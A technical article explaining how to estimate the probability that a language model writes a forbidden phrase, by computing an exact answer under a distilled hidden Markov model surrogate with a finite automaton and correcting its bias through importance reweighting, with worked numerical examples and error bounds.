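# Correcting a tractable surrogate's bias by reweighting its samples with language-model likelihoods

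## The probability to be estimated and the two models involved

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The same prompt can therefore lead to many continuations, and people who assess a model's safety often need to know how probable a certain kind of continuation is. A typical question is how likely the model is to write a particular forbidden phrase within 30 tokens of a given prompt.

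No practical method computes the probability exactly for a modern language model. It can be computed exactly for a much simpler statistical model that imitates the language model, but the imitation is imperfect, so the result is biased. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique, can remove this bias. The evaluator draws continuations from the simple model and weights each one according to how likely the language model is to produce it. This correction takes computing time and adds random error, so the uncorrected estimate is sometimes the better choice.

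### The target model and the event

The *target model*, written p, is the language model under study together with the decoding settings that its users apply. The settings are part of the definition because changing them changes the probabilities, which gives a different target model with its own answer to the evaluator's question. Temperature, for example, sharpens the next-token probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled responses to one prompt from one model at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

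The *event*, A, is the set of continuations whose total probability the evaluator wants. In the example it contains every 30-token continuation in which the phrase appears; if the model stops early, an end marker fills the unused positions. The *event probability* is

θ = p(A) = Σ p(x), summed over every continuation x in A.

All these probabilities are conditional on the prompt, which is fixed and omitted from the notation. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define a prompt's harmful probability as a sum of the same form and use an automatic judge to decide which continuations are harmful. They tested four models on 100 harmful requests, and all four refused every request under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Yet the harmful probability, computed over a limited set of likely continuations, was 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models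 and 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, so a single refusal is weak evidence about θ.

Each term of the sum is cheap to compute. By the chain rule of probability,

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x₃₀ | x₁ … x₂₉),

and every factor is a next-token probability, which is what a language model outputs. Once the whole text exists, a transformer (the usual architecture) returns the next-token probabilities at all positions in a single pass. Multiplying the 30 relevant numbers gives p(x) without approximation. The text need not come from the language model, and reweighting depends on this: the target model can score a continuation that some other model wrote.

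The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³⁰, or about 10¹⁴¹, continuations of length 30. Summing only over those in A barely helps, because even if a two-token phrase is fixed at the start, the other 28 positions are free, which leaves more than 10¹³¹ continuations.

One approach, used by Kapoor and colleagues, is to follow only the most likely branches. At each step, they keep the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the probability, with a cap on the number of tokens. If the cap never takes effect, the share of the total probability retained after L steps is at least the per-step share raised to the power L. For a per-step share of 95% and 30 steps, that guarantees only 21%. The total probability of the harmful continuations in the retained tree is a lower bound on θ, but a rare phrase may well lie in the discarded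 branches.

### Naive sampling as the baseline

The obvious alternative is to let the target model write N continuations and count the share that falls in A. This is *naive sampling*. It is unbiased: its average over many repetitions equals θ. Each draw is a hit with probability θ, so the variance of the estimate is θ(1 − θ)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by θ gives the relative standard error,

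√((1 − θ)/(Nθ)), which is close to 1/√(Nθ) when θ is small.

Setting this to 10% gives N ≈ 100/θ, or about 100 expected hits. Estimating θ for one prompt and one phrase then takes 10,000 continuations if θ = 0.01, which is easy, but 100 million continuations, with up to three billion generated tokens, if θ is one in a million.

Smaller samples often give no hits. If θ is one in a million, a million draws have a 37% chance of finding nothing. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the standard confidence interval then has a lower limit of zero, so we cannot tell from the data whether the event is rare or impossible. The same problem arises in constrained generation, which aims to produce text that satisfies a rule. The simplest unbiased method is to sample until a text complies. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) call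 this method impractical for non-trivial constraints because the acceptance rate can be vanishingly low. Any more elaborate estimator of θ has to require less total computation than 100/θ simple draws.

### The surrogate and the automaton

The *surrogate*, written q, is a model that imitates the target model and whose structure allows an exact sum over A. The usual choice is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). An HMM has a fixed number h of hidden states and three tables of probabilities. The initial table gives the probability of starting in each state, the transition table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the emission table gives the probability of each token in each state. To write a text, the HMM draws a first state, emits a token from it, moves to a new state, emits again, and so on. For tokens x and hidden states z, the joint probability is

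q(x, z) = q(z₁) q(x₁ | z₁) × Π q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) q(xₜ | zₜ), with the product running over t = 2 … n.

The probability of the text alone, q(x), is the sum of this expression over all paths through the hidden states.

In an HMM, earlier tokens can influence later ones only through the current hidden state. This makes the HMM easy to compute with but poor at using the context in a prompt. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the information a prefix can carry about its continuation is at most the logarithm of the number of states, which is 12 bits for 4,096 states. In the paper's illustration, an HMM that imitates GPT-2 large gave nearly the same next-token distribution after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one", although a reader would expect "season" or "game" only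 after the first.

An HMM is one example of a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that encodes a distribution. In an HMM, the products multiply table entries and the sums run over hidden states. Exact totals are possible in such a network if each product combines factors about different token positions and each sum combines alternatives about the same positions. A total over all values of one token can then be moved down through the network to the inputs for that token, where it is trivial to compute. This method does not work for a transformer, because each of its next-token probabilities depends on the whole preceding text.

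The event also needs a compact form. A *finite automaton* reads tokens one by one, moves between finitely many states, and accepts a sequence if it ends in one of certain accepting states. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, give an automaton for the event that the phrase "gets cold" appears. Treating each word as one token, it needs three states:

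- State A is the start. The token "gets" leads to B, and any other token leads back to A.
- State B means that the last token was "gets". The token "cold" leads to C, another "gets" stays in B, and anything else returns to A.
- State C is the accepting state. No later token leads out of it.

Three states thus describe a set of continuations far too large to list. The automaton's size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens in the phrase. Standard constructions combine automata by "and", "or" and "not", so an automaton can also represent a list of forbidden phrases or spelling variants.

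This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each state and token lead to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it can be far smaller. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, give the example of a rule about the k-th token from the end, which needs a number of states proportional to k in nondeterministic form and to 2ᵏ in deterministic form. There is generally no convenient automaton of either kind for an event such as "a neural classifier labels this text harmful", the kind of event that Kapoor and colleagues measure.

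Given an HMM and a deterministic automaton, a short recursion computes the *surrogate probability* q(A) exactly.

### Distillation

To make the surrogate resemble the target model, one samples a large body of text from the target model and fits the surrogate's tables to it by maximum likelihood, choosing the tables that make the sampled text as probable as possible. This is *distillation*. Its objective has a direct link to a measure of distance between the two models, the *KL divergence*:

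KL(p, q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], with x drawn from p.

The first term does not involve q, so raising the surrogate's average log-likelihood on text from p is the same as lowering KL(p, q). The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It adds up over tokens, so an average gap of 0.1 nats per token becomes 3 nats over 30 tokens.

The order of p and q matters because KL(p, q) is infinite if the target model can produce a text to which the surrogate gives probability zero. Minimizing it therefore pushes the surrogate to cover whatever the target model writes. That suits reweighting, which cannot correct for continuations that the surrogate never produces. But the KL divergence is an average over typical text, so rare events have little influence on it. In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) trained an HMM with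 4,096 hidden states on 32-token samples from GPT-2 large, using 200,000 fresh samples in each of 40 rounds, or eight million in all. An event that occurs in one sampled text per million would appear in about eight of them. A surrogate can therefore fit very well on average and still give the wrong probability to the phrase that the evaluator cares about.

Nothing in the training refers to A. One distilled surrogate serves for every phrase, and a new event requires only a new automaton.

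### Two uses of the surrogate

An evaluator can compute q(A) from the surrogate and report it in place of θ. Yidou-Weng and colleagues describe this substitution as a general way to handle questions about future text. It involves no sampling error, but it has a bias of unknown size. Sun and Meel prove tight error bounds relative to the exact HMM calculation, and state that these bounds do not cover the gap between the HMM and the language model.

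The surrogate can also supply samples. The evaluator draws continuations from it, preferably only ones in A, and gives each one an *importance weight*. This weight is the continuation's probability under the target model divided by its probability under the distribution it was drawn from, called the *proposal*. The surrogate's errors then affect how much the estimate varies, but not its average value.

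### Origins

Sampling from a simple model to estimate quantities under a neural one predates modern language models. Bengio and Senécal (2003), in *Quick Training of Probabilistic Neural Nets by Importance Sampling*, used it to speed up training. For each training example, their network had to evaluate every word in the vocabulary to compute an average over its own next-word distribution. They estimated that average by drawing a few words from a proposal distribution and reweighting them. The proposal was a unigram model, which uses only word frequencies and ignores context. It is the simplest of the n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it.

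In a follow-up report, *Adaptive Importance Sampling to Accelerate Training of a Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Senécal and Bengio (2003) reported that the first method gave a 19-fold speedup on a corpus of about 1.2 million words. However, its unigram table stayed fixed while the network learned, and the number of samples needed grew exponentially as the two diverged. Switching during training to a bigram or trigram model, which takes one or two preceding words into account, made the problem worse. Continually adjusting the n-gram proposal to follow the network did help, and training then took 26 hours, compared with 113 days for the conventional method.

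In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) implemented the 2003 method as a baseline, with a sample size that adapted during training, and found that it diverged in virtually every run. In all the failures, extremely large weights appeared once the network differed enough from the unigram proposal. The only run that did not diverge was one where the network just had to learn the unigram distribution. These experiments concern single words and a target that changed during training. A finished language model is fixed, which gives more time to fit a surrogate to it, but moderate mismatches still compound because the weight of a 30-token continuation is a product of 30 ratios.

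The HMM surrogates come from work on constrained generation. GeLaTo (Zhang et al., 2023) distilled an HMM from GPT-2 large and used it to steer the model towards sentences containing given keywords. Ctrl-G (Zhang et al., 2024) extended the approach to any constraint that can be written as a deterministic automaton, and to the seven-billion-parameter model TULU2-7B. Both systems multiply the language model's probability for each candidate token by the HMM's probability that the constraint will be satisfied after that token, then rescale the products to sum to one.

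Their good results on text quality are only indirect evidence that q(A) is close to θ. If the HMM overestimates the chance of success tenfold for every candidate token, the rescaling cancels the error and the generated text is unaffected, but an evaluator who reports q(A) is wrong by a factor of ten. More recently, Dang and colleagues combined the two lines of work by multiplying a distilled HMM with an automaton to build proposals, then reweighting the resulting samples towards the language model's distribution.

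## The surrogate's exact answer and how far it can be wrong

The surrogate probability q(A) sums over as many continuations as θ does, but it is feasible to compute because an HMM and an automaton each summarize the past in a single state. Once we know the hidden state and the automaton state at some position, the earlier tokens no longer affect whether the continuation ends up in A. All continuations that pass through the same pair of states at that position can therefore share one calculation.

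### The backward recursion

Suppose that the continuation has n tokens. Let βₜ(z, s) be the surrogate's probability that the automaton will accept the finished continuation, given that the hidden state at position t is z and the automaton is in state s after reading token t. At the last position there is nothing left to happen, so βₙ(z, s) is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 if it is not. Earlier values follow from later ones. Zhang and colleagues give the recursion that Ctrl-G uses:

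βₜ(z, s) = Σ q(z′ | z) × E(z′, s → s′) × βₜ₊₁(z′, s′), summed over every next hidden state z′ and every next automaton state s′.

Here E(z′, s → s′) is the total probability that hidden state z′ emits a token that moves the automaton from s to s′. These totals only need to be computed once, and they reduce a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens to a few numbers per hidden state.

The prompt comes in at the last step. Let π(z) be the probability that the first hidden state of the continuation is z, given the prompt. The forward algorithm, a standard procedure that runs an HMM through a text token by token, supplies π. With s₀ as the automaton's start state,

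q(A) = Σ π(z) × E(z, s₀ → s) × β₁(z, s), summed over every z and s.

A tiny case shows the steps. Take the event that "gets cold" appears within three tokens. Call the three states of its automaton *start*, *partial* and *done* instead of A, B and C. Let the HMM have two hidden states:

- State 1 emits "gets" with probability 0.2 and some other word with probability 0.8, but never "cold". The next state is 1 or 2 with equal probability.
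- State 2 emits "cold" with probability 0.5 and some other word with probability 0.5, but never "gets". The next state is always 1.

The value for *done* is always 1. The recursion fills in the rest of the table from the top row down:

| Tokens read | State 1, start | State 1, partial | State 2, start | State 2, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

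The entry 0.25, for example, is the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2 (0.5) times the probability of then emitting "cold" (0.5). If the prompt makes state 1 certain at the first position, the first token is "gets" with probability 0.2 and another word with probability 0.8. "Gets" leads to *partial*, and any other word leads back to *start*. The probability that the phrase appears is therefore 0.2 × 0.275 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.075. Direct counting gives the same total, because the phrase fills positions 1 and 2 with probability 0.05 and positions 2 and 3 with probability 0.025.

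The number of multiplications grows in proportion to n × m × h², where m is the number of edges in the automaton, meaning pairs of states with at least one token leading from one to the other. The "gets cold" automaton has six edges, so 30 tokens and 4,096 hidden states require about three billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Yidou-Weng and colleagues point out that the backward values do not depend on the prompt, so an evaluator can store and reuse them. Testing another thousand prompts for the same phrase then requires only a thousand forward passes. The table for 30 tokens also contains the answer for every shorter length, since the values depend only on how many tokens remain.

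### When the answer is exact

The recursion adds up paths through the automaton. In a deterministic automaton, every continuation follows exactly one path and so counts once, which makes the result exactly q(A), apart from rounding. Yidou-Weng and colleagues also list unambiguous context-free grammars, which give each text at most one parse and can describe nested structures such as matching brackets. For probabilistic circuits in general, the event can also be written as a circuit that outputs 1 for continuations in A and 0 for all others. If the two circuits split up the token positions in compatible ways, their product is also a circuit whose totals can be computed exactly. Dang and colleagues use this to multiply an HMM by an automaton, which gives a larger HMM whose hidden states each pair a state of the original HMM with an automaton edge.

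With a nondeterministic automaton, the same calculation weights each continuation by its number of accepting paths. Sun and Meel give the example of a rule requiring "Alice" and "Bob" to occur two positions apart. The sequence "Alice Bob Bob Alice" satisfies it twice, once with the first and third words and once with the second and fourth, and their automaton has an accepting path for each. The calculation returns the expected number of accepting paths, which is at least q(A) and can exceed 1.

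Making the automaton deterministic removes the overcounting, but the result may be too large to build. For the SQL grammar that Dang and colleagues used, the nondeterministic automaton over characters had 7,999 states and the deterministic one had 57,263. Over tokens, the nondeterministic automaton had 31,858 states, and constructing the deterministic one ran out of memory. An efficient exact method for all nondeterministic automata is unlikely to exist, because even counting the accepted sequences of a given length, without any probabilities, is #P-complete.

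Sun and Meel therefore use an approximate method, NFA-LM. It also works backward, but for each pair of states it stores a number and random samples of possible endings. If several next states lead to the same ending, it keeps only the copy that passes through the first of them in a fixed order, so each ending counts once. The count of kept samples, divided by the sampling rate, estimates the total probability without bias, and taking medians over repetitions makes large errors unlikely. For any given continuation that the HMM can produce, the estimates at all its prefixes are within a relative error ε of the exact HMM values, with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time is polynomial but grows with the cube of the number of automaton states.

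In their experiments, Sun and Meel set ε and δ to 0.1 and allowed automata of up to 50 states. For one of the two language models, they could check 232 of 500 cases against brute-force calculation, and the largest relative error was about 0.003. But their HMMs had only 128 hidden states. Running time grows with the square of that number, so in theory an HMM with 4,096 states would take about a thousand times as long. An evaluator with a list of forbidden phrases can avoid this problem because the deterministic automaton for such a list is small.

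### How large the bias can be

Even an exact q(A) describes only the surrogate, so its bias, q(A) − θ, depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target model. Let D be KL(p, q), the divergence over the whole continuation for the given prompt. Two standard inequalities bound the bias in terms of D.

Pinsker's inequality states that the probabilities two distributions give to any one event differ by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. For the event A this means

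|q(A) − θ| ≤ √(D/2).

Suppose D = 0.01, which over 30 tokens is about 0.0003 nats per token and would be an extremely close fit. The limit is then 0.071. If the surrogate gives q(A) = 0.0001, we learn only that θ is between 0 and 0.071, which is useless for a rare event. To lower the limit to 0.0001, D would have to be 0.00000002.

A sharper inequality comes from ignoring everything about a continuation except whether it belongs to A. Discarding detail cannot increase a KL divergence, so

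θ log(θ/q(A)) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − q(A))) ≤ D.

The part that begins with (1 − θ) is never less than −θ. Moving it to the right-hand side and dividing by θ gives

log(θ/q(A)) ≤ 1 + D/θ.

For D = 0.01 and θ = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 101, so the surrogate's answer may be too low by a factor of as much as e¹⁰¹, or about 10⁴⁴. A surrogate can nearly reach this bound by copying the target model perfectly, except that it divides the probability of every continuation in A by almost e¹⁰¹ and scales up the rest slightly to compensate. This adds only 0.01 nats to the divergence. Distillation is unlikely to produce this exact surrogate, but it can produce a similar error, because if the phrase never occurs in the training samples, nothing in the objective stops its probability from falling towards zero.

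Overestimates are much more limited. With the same D and θ, q(A) cannot exceed about 0.0105, which is 105 times the true value. Giving A more probability means taking it from text that the target model writes often, which immediately raises the KL divergence.

In practice the evaluator knows q(A) and wants to bound θ. The following table gives the bounds from the sharper inequality when q(A) is one in a million.

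| D over the whole continuation | Per token, for 30 tokens | Pinsker limit on the bias | Largest θ compatible with q(A) = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.071 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.1 | none | 0.26 |

Even in the top row, the true probability could be 1,600 times the reported one. At 0.1 nats per token, an event with a surrogate probability of one in a million could occur in a quarter of all continuations.

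These calculations also assume that D is known. An evaluator can estimate it by drawing texts from the target model and averaging log p(x) − log q(x), but the estimate tends to miss the errors that matter here. In the example with the factor of e¹⁰¹, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing none from A. The estimated divergence would then be about −0.0001 instead of 0.01, which would make the surrogate look perfect.

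### The limited memory of a hidden Markov model

The size of D in practice depends partly on the structure of the HMM. For a fixed phrase and length, the sum for q(A) above is a weighted average of h numbers, one for each possible first hidden state. The prompt changes only the weights. In the tiny example, the number is 0.075 for state 1 and 0.05 for state 2, so q(A) lies between these values for any prompt. In a real HMM, q(A) likewise cannot exceed the largest of the h numbers. A prompt that quotes a forbidden phrase and asks the model to repeat it may bring θ close to 1, but q(A) will stay low unless one of the hidden states represents that situation.

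The same limit underlies the proposition of Yidou-Weng and colleagues on how much information a prefix can carry. It bounds the mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, in any model where the prefix influences the continuation only through a hidden state z with h possible values:

I(prefix; continuation) ≤ entropy of z ≤ log h.

The limit holds because the continuation cannot carry more information about the prefix than z does, and z cannot carry more than its own entropy, which is at most log h. For 4,096 states, the limit is 12 bits, or 8.3 nats. Doubling the number of states raises it by only 0.7 nats but quadruples the computation needed for the backward recursion.

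The proposition concerns information within the surrogate. The same structure also limits how closely the surrogate can follow the target model. The following inequality is a derivation, not a result from the paper. Let x be a prefix and y its continuation, both drawn from the target model, and let I be their mutual information under that model. The surrogate's prediction is a mixture, q(y | x) = Σ q(z | x) q(y | z), with weights that are at most 1. It is therefore no larger than the plain sum Σ q(y | z), which equals h × m(y), where m is the average of the h distributions. It follows that

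average KL = E[log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)] ≥ E[log p(y | x) − log m(y)] − log h ≥ I − log h.

The last step holds because E[log p(y | x) − log m(y)] equals I plus the KL divergence between p(y) and m(y), and KL divergence is never negative.

Suppose each prefix contains ten random digits and the target model always repeats them. Then I is at least 23 nats, and an HMM with 4,096 states has an average divergence of at least 14.7 nats, no matter how long it is trained. If I is smaller than log h, the inequality gives no information. The inequality gives only a minimum for the error, which training may not reach.

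The inequality is also an average over prefixes, so an evaluator interested in only one prompt might distil a separate surrogate from continuations of that prompt. The bottleneck would then apply only between earlier and later parts of the continuation. But the training data would take a lot of computation to generate relative to what they add. Dang and colleagues sampled two million texts to distil an HMM from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two million continuations of a single prompt would already give a naive estimate with a relative standard error of 10% at θ = 0.00005, without a surrogate.

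### What better surrogates achieve

One remedy is a larger HMM, but the gains have diminished with size. In *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, Chiu and Rush (2020) trained HMMs with 32,768 states, keeping the computation manageable by letting each word come from only 256 of them. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where lower is better. On the test part of the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, their HMM reached 116.0, compared with 141.2 for a conventional 5-gram model and 57.3 for a strong recurrent neural network of the time. The gap between the HMM and the neural network is 0.7 nats per token. This is a difference in fit to human text, not a KL divergence between the two models, but it gives an idea of the scale. Performance kept improving up to 65,536 states, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

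An HMM can also lose information that it has enough states to hold. In the coach and employee example, telling the two prefixes apart takes at most 0.7 nats, far below the limit of 8.3 nats for 4,096 states, yet the HMM barely distinguished them. An HMM must update its hidden state using the same fixed tables it uses to predict future tokens, and these tables evidently encoded the prefix poorly.

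Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore separate the two tasks in Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA). The target model reads the prefix, and a small trained layer converts its internal representation into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM's tables then predict the continuation as before. Only π changes in the formula for q(A). The backward recursion stays the same, so the result is still exact for the surrogate, and the limit of log h still applies. With this encoder, the predictions after "coach" shifted clearly towards words like "season" and "game".

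For the main comparison, the researchers sampled ten million 32-token texts from GPT-2 large, split each at a random point, and trained the surrogates to predict the second part from the first. On 10,000 held-out texts, the neural encoder lowered perplexity by roughly 10–15% across different numbers of hidden states, and by 60% for the next token alone. The gain is largest for the next token because the first few tokens depend most on the prefix and the hidden state has not yet drifted.

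The target model's entropy does not change, so any fall in the logarithm of the surrogate's perplexity is an equal fall in the KL divergence per token. A 10–15% reduction in perplexity lowers the divergence by 0.11 to 0.16 nats per token, and the 60% reduction lowers it by 0.92 nats on the next token. Given the table above, improvements of this size matter. They also suggest that the standard HMM was well outside the range where q(A) is informative about a rare event, since its divergence must have been at least as large as the amount removed.

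Other changes to the surrogate had mixed results. Training an additional transformer layer, or fine-tuning the whole language model as the encoder, lowered perplexity further but required more computation. Replacing the HMM's full tables with a sparser structure allowed many more hidden states, but a sparse HMM with 16,384 states was not significantly better than a full HMM with 1,024 states that needed similar computation.

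A lower divergence tightens both limits on the bias, so a better surrogate will usually give a more accurate q(A). But an evaluator cannot use the divergence to work out how much bias remains for a particular phrase. The perplexity reductions only compare one surrogate with another, so they don't show how far the better one still is from the target model. Scoring the held-out texts with the target model would measure that distance, but only on average over typical text.

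Comparing the answers of two surrogates also doesn't show how wrong either one is. If the weaker one gives one in a million and the better one gives one in a hundred thousand, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be. If they agree, they may share the same error, particularly if both learned from samples in which the phrase never occurred. The quality of guided text is not a reliable measure of the surrogate's errors, since rescaling can hide them. Quality does depend on how well the surrogate fits, though. In the GeLaTo experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that quality scores rose with the HMM's log-likelihood during training.

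What the evaluator needs is the target model's probability for texts that actually belong to A. As long as the surrogate gives some probability to every continuation in A that the target model can write,

θ/q(A) = the average of p(x)/q(x) over continuations x drawn from the surrogate within A.

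## Reweighting the surrogate's samples, step by step

An evaluator can estimate this average by drawing continuations from the surrogate within A and scoring them with the target model. Multiplying the result by q(A) gives an estimate of the event probability:

θ̂ = q(A) × (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), where x₁ … x_N are independent draws from q(x | A).

Here q(x | A) is the surrogate's distribution restricted to the event A. It equals q(x)/q(A) for a continuation in A and zero for any other. The estimate is the surrogate's uncorrected answer multiplied by a correction factor that the evaluator measures with the target model. A factor of 2 means the surrogate gives the event half its true probability.

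The importance weight of a draw is p(x)/q(x | A), which equals q(A) × p(x)/q(x), so the estimate is also the plain average of the weights.

### The procedure

1. Compute q(A) with the backward recursion and keep the table of values βₜ(z, s).
2. Draw N continuations from q(x | A) with the help of that table.
3. For each continuation, compute p(x) with one pass of the language model and q(x) with one pass of the HMM's forward algorithm.
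4. Average the ratios p(x)/q(x) and multiply by q(A).

Sampling within A involves no trial and error, because the table already holds the probability of success from every pair of states. Suppose that the HMM is in hidden state z and the automaton in state s after token t. The sampler draws the next hidden state z′ and the next token x′ together, with probability

q(z′ | z) × q(x′ | z′) × βₜ₊₁(z′, s′) / βₜ(z, s),

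where s′ is the automaton state that x′ leads to. Without the two β values, this is how the HMM normally writes text. The ratio of β values favours tokens that make the event more likely and excludes tokens that make it impossible. For the first token, π(z′) replaces q(z′ | z) and q(A) replaces βₜ(z, s).

Multiplying these probabilities over all positions shows that the method is exact. Each β in a numerator cancels with the same β in the next denominator, and the final β is 1 because the automaton has accepted. This leaves the joint probability of the tokens and hidden states, divided by q(A). Summing over the hidden states gives q(x)/q(A), as required.

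In the two-state HMM, the probability q(A) that "gets cold" appears within three tokens was 0.075. Conditioning on this event ensures that every draw contains the phrase. It raises the probability that the first token is "gets" from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.275/0.075, or 0.73. After "gets", the next token is "cold" with probability 0.25/0.275, or 0.91. Otherwise it is a second "gets", which "cold" must then follow. If the first token is another word, the next two must be "gets cold".

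This technique, known as backward filtering and forward sampling, is older than neural language models. *The OS\* Algorithm* (2012) applied it to a weighted automaton that stood in for an n-gram language model with a longer context. It then compared each sampled sentence's probabilities under the two models and refined the automaton when their ratio was far below 1.

The denominator of each weight must be q(x), the total probability of the text over all hidden paths. The sampler produces a hidden path along with each text, so it is easy to divide by the joint probability of text and path by mistake. That would count p(x) once for every path that can produce x. In an HMM with 4,096 states and no zeros in its tables, a 30-token text has more than 10¹⁰⁸ such paths.

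### Unbiasedness and its one condition

The expected weight of a single draw is

Σ q(x | A) × p(x)/q(x | A) = Σ p(x) = θ, with both sums over every x in A.

Averaging N draws does not change the expected value, so θ̂ is unbiased for any N, even N = 1. *AND/OR Importance Sampling* (Gogate and Dechter, 2012) rewrites a sum as an expected weight in the same way to compute the probability of observed evidence in a Bayesian network, a model that links variables through probability tables. For language models, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a line-by-line proof for any unnormalized target. Here that target is p(x) inside A and zero outside it.

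The proof multiplies and divides by q(x | A), which is valid only where q(x | A) is not zero. The surrogate must therefore give positive probability to every continuation in A that the target model can produce. If it doesn't, the sum leaves out those it misses, and the estimate is on average too low by their total probability. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, call such an omission a "false zero" and point out that taking more samples cannot fix it.

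The two-state HMM violates the condition. It can't generate "gets cold cold", which belongs to the event, because state 2 always leads to state 1 and state 1 never emits "cold". If the target model generates this text with probability 0.001, the estimate is on average at least 0.001 too low. An evaluator can prevent this by adding a small positive amount to every entry of the HMM's tables, rescaling them and recomputing q(A). The condition then holds, but a continuation with a tiny surrogate probability may still never appear in a sample of practical size.

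The surrogate can assign zero probability to any continuation outside A, since those continuations do not enter the sum. Zeros in the target model are also harmless. If its decoding settings rule out a token, any continuation containing that token gets a weight of zero.

### The variance of the estimate

Unbiasedness is of little use if the weights vary wildly. To see how much they vary, write p(x | A) for the target model's distribution restricted to the event. Within A, p(x) = θ × p(x | A), so dividing a weight by θ gives

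weight/θ = p(x | A)/q(x | A).

This ratio has a mean of 1. Its variance is the *chi-square divergence* between the two restricted distributions:

χ² = Σ q(x | A) × [p(x | A)/q(x | A) − 1]² = Σ p(x | A)²/q(x | A) − 1, summed over every x in A.

The draws are independent, so averaging N of them divides the variance by N. The relative variance of θ̂ is χ²/N, and its relative standard error is √(χ²/N). A relative standard error of 10% therefore takes 100 × χ² samples. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how the chi-square divergence controls the worst error over a large class of averages in importance sampling generally, while for θ̂ it gives the relative variance exactly.

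### A worked example

Suppose that A contains only three continuations, with these probabilities:

| Continuation | p | q | p within A | q within A | p/q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 |

Adding up the columns gives θ = 0.01 and q(A) = 0.005, so the surrogate's uncorrected answer is half the true value. The expected weight is

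0.4 × 0.015 + 0.4 × 0.0075 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.006 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.01,

which equals θ. The chi-square divergence is

0.6²/0.4 + 0.3²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.2 − 1 = 0.9 + 0.225 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.175.

The relative variance is therefore 0.175 for one sample and 0.175/N for N samples. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes 17.5 samples, rounded up to 18. Naive sampling from the target model takes 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900, continuations. With only 18, the evaluator would have an 83% chance of seeing no hits.

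A typical run might draw the first continuation eight times, the second six times and the third four times. The ratios then add up to 24 + 9 + 4 = 37 and average 2.06. Multiplying this average by 0.005 gives an estimate of 0.0103. The evaluator only needs to know q(A) and the two probabilities of each sampled text. A realistic event contains far too many texts to list, but the calculation is the same.

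The saving depends on sampling within A. An evaluator could instead draw from the whole surrogate and give a weight of zero to every continuation outside A. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its relative variance for one sample would be

(1 + χ²)/q(A) − 1,

which is 234 in the example. A 10% standard error would then take 23,400 samples, more than twice as many as naive sampling. Most of the draws would miss the event, and the surrogate misses it even more often than the target model does.

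Some proposals, unlike an HMM with a deterministic automaton, do not allow exact sampling within the event, so their samples have to be checked. In *Estimating Surprisal from the Speech Signal*, Hopton, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of a spoken word under language models that generate sequences of sound units. A word can have a vast number of pronunciations, so its probability is a sum much like θ. Their proposal was a text-to-speech model, which they used to generate 500 recordings of each test sentence. The recordings were likely but not guaranteed to contain the intended words, so they checked each one with a speech recognizer and gave those that failed a weight of zero. Depending on the speech model, the method produced an estimate for 66% to 82% of the 1,229 words.

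### Which of the surrogate's errors matter

The variance formula contains only the restricted distributions p(x | A) and q(x | A), so the surrogate's error in the total probability of A doesn't affect it. If all three surrogate probabilities in the example were ten times smaller, q(A) would be 0.0005 and the uncorrected answer would be wrong by a factor of 20. But the ratios p/q would be ten times larger, so the weights and the relative variance would stay the same.

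The extreme surrogate, which underestimates θ by a factor of almost e¹⁰¹, divides the probability of every continuation in A by the same number, so the ratio p(x)/q(x) equals that number for all of them. Once the evaluator reweights the samples, a single draw therefore gives θ exactly.

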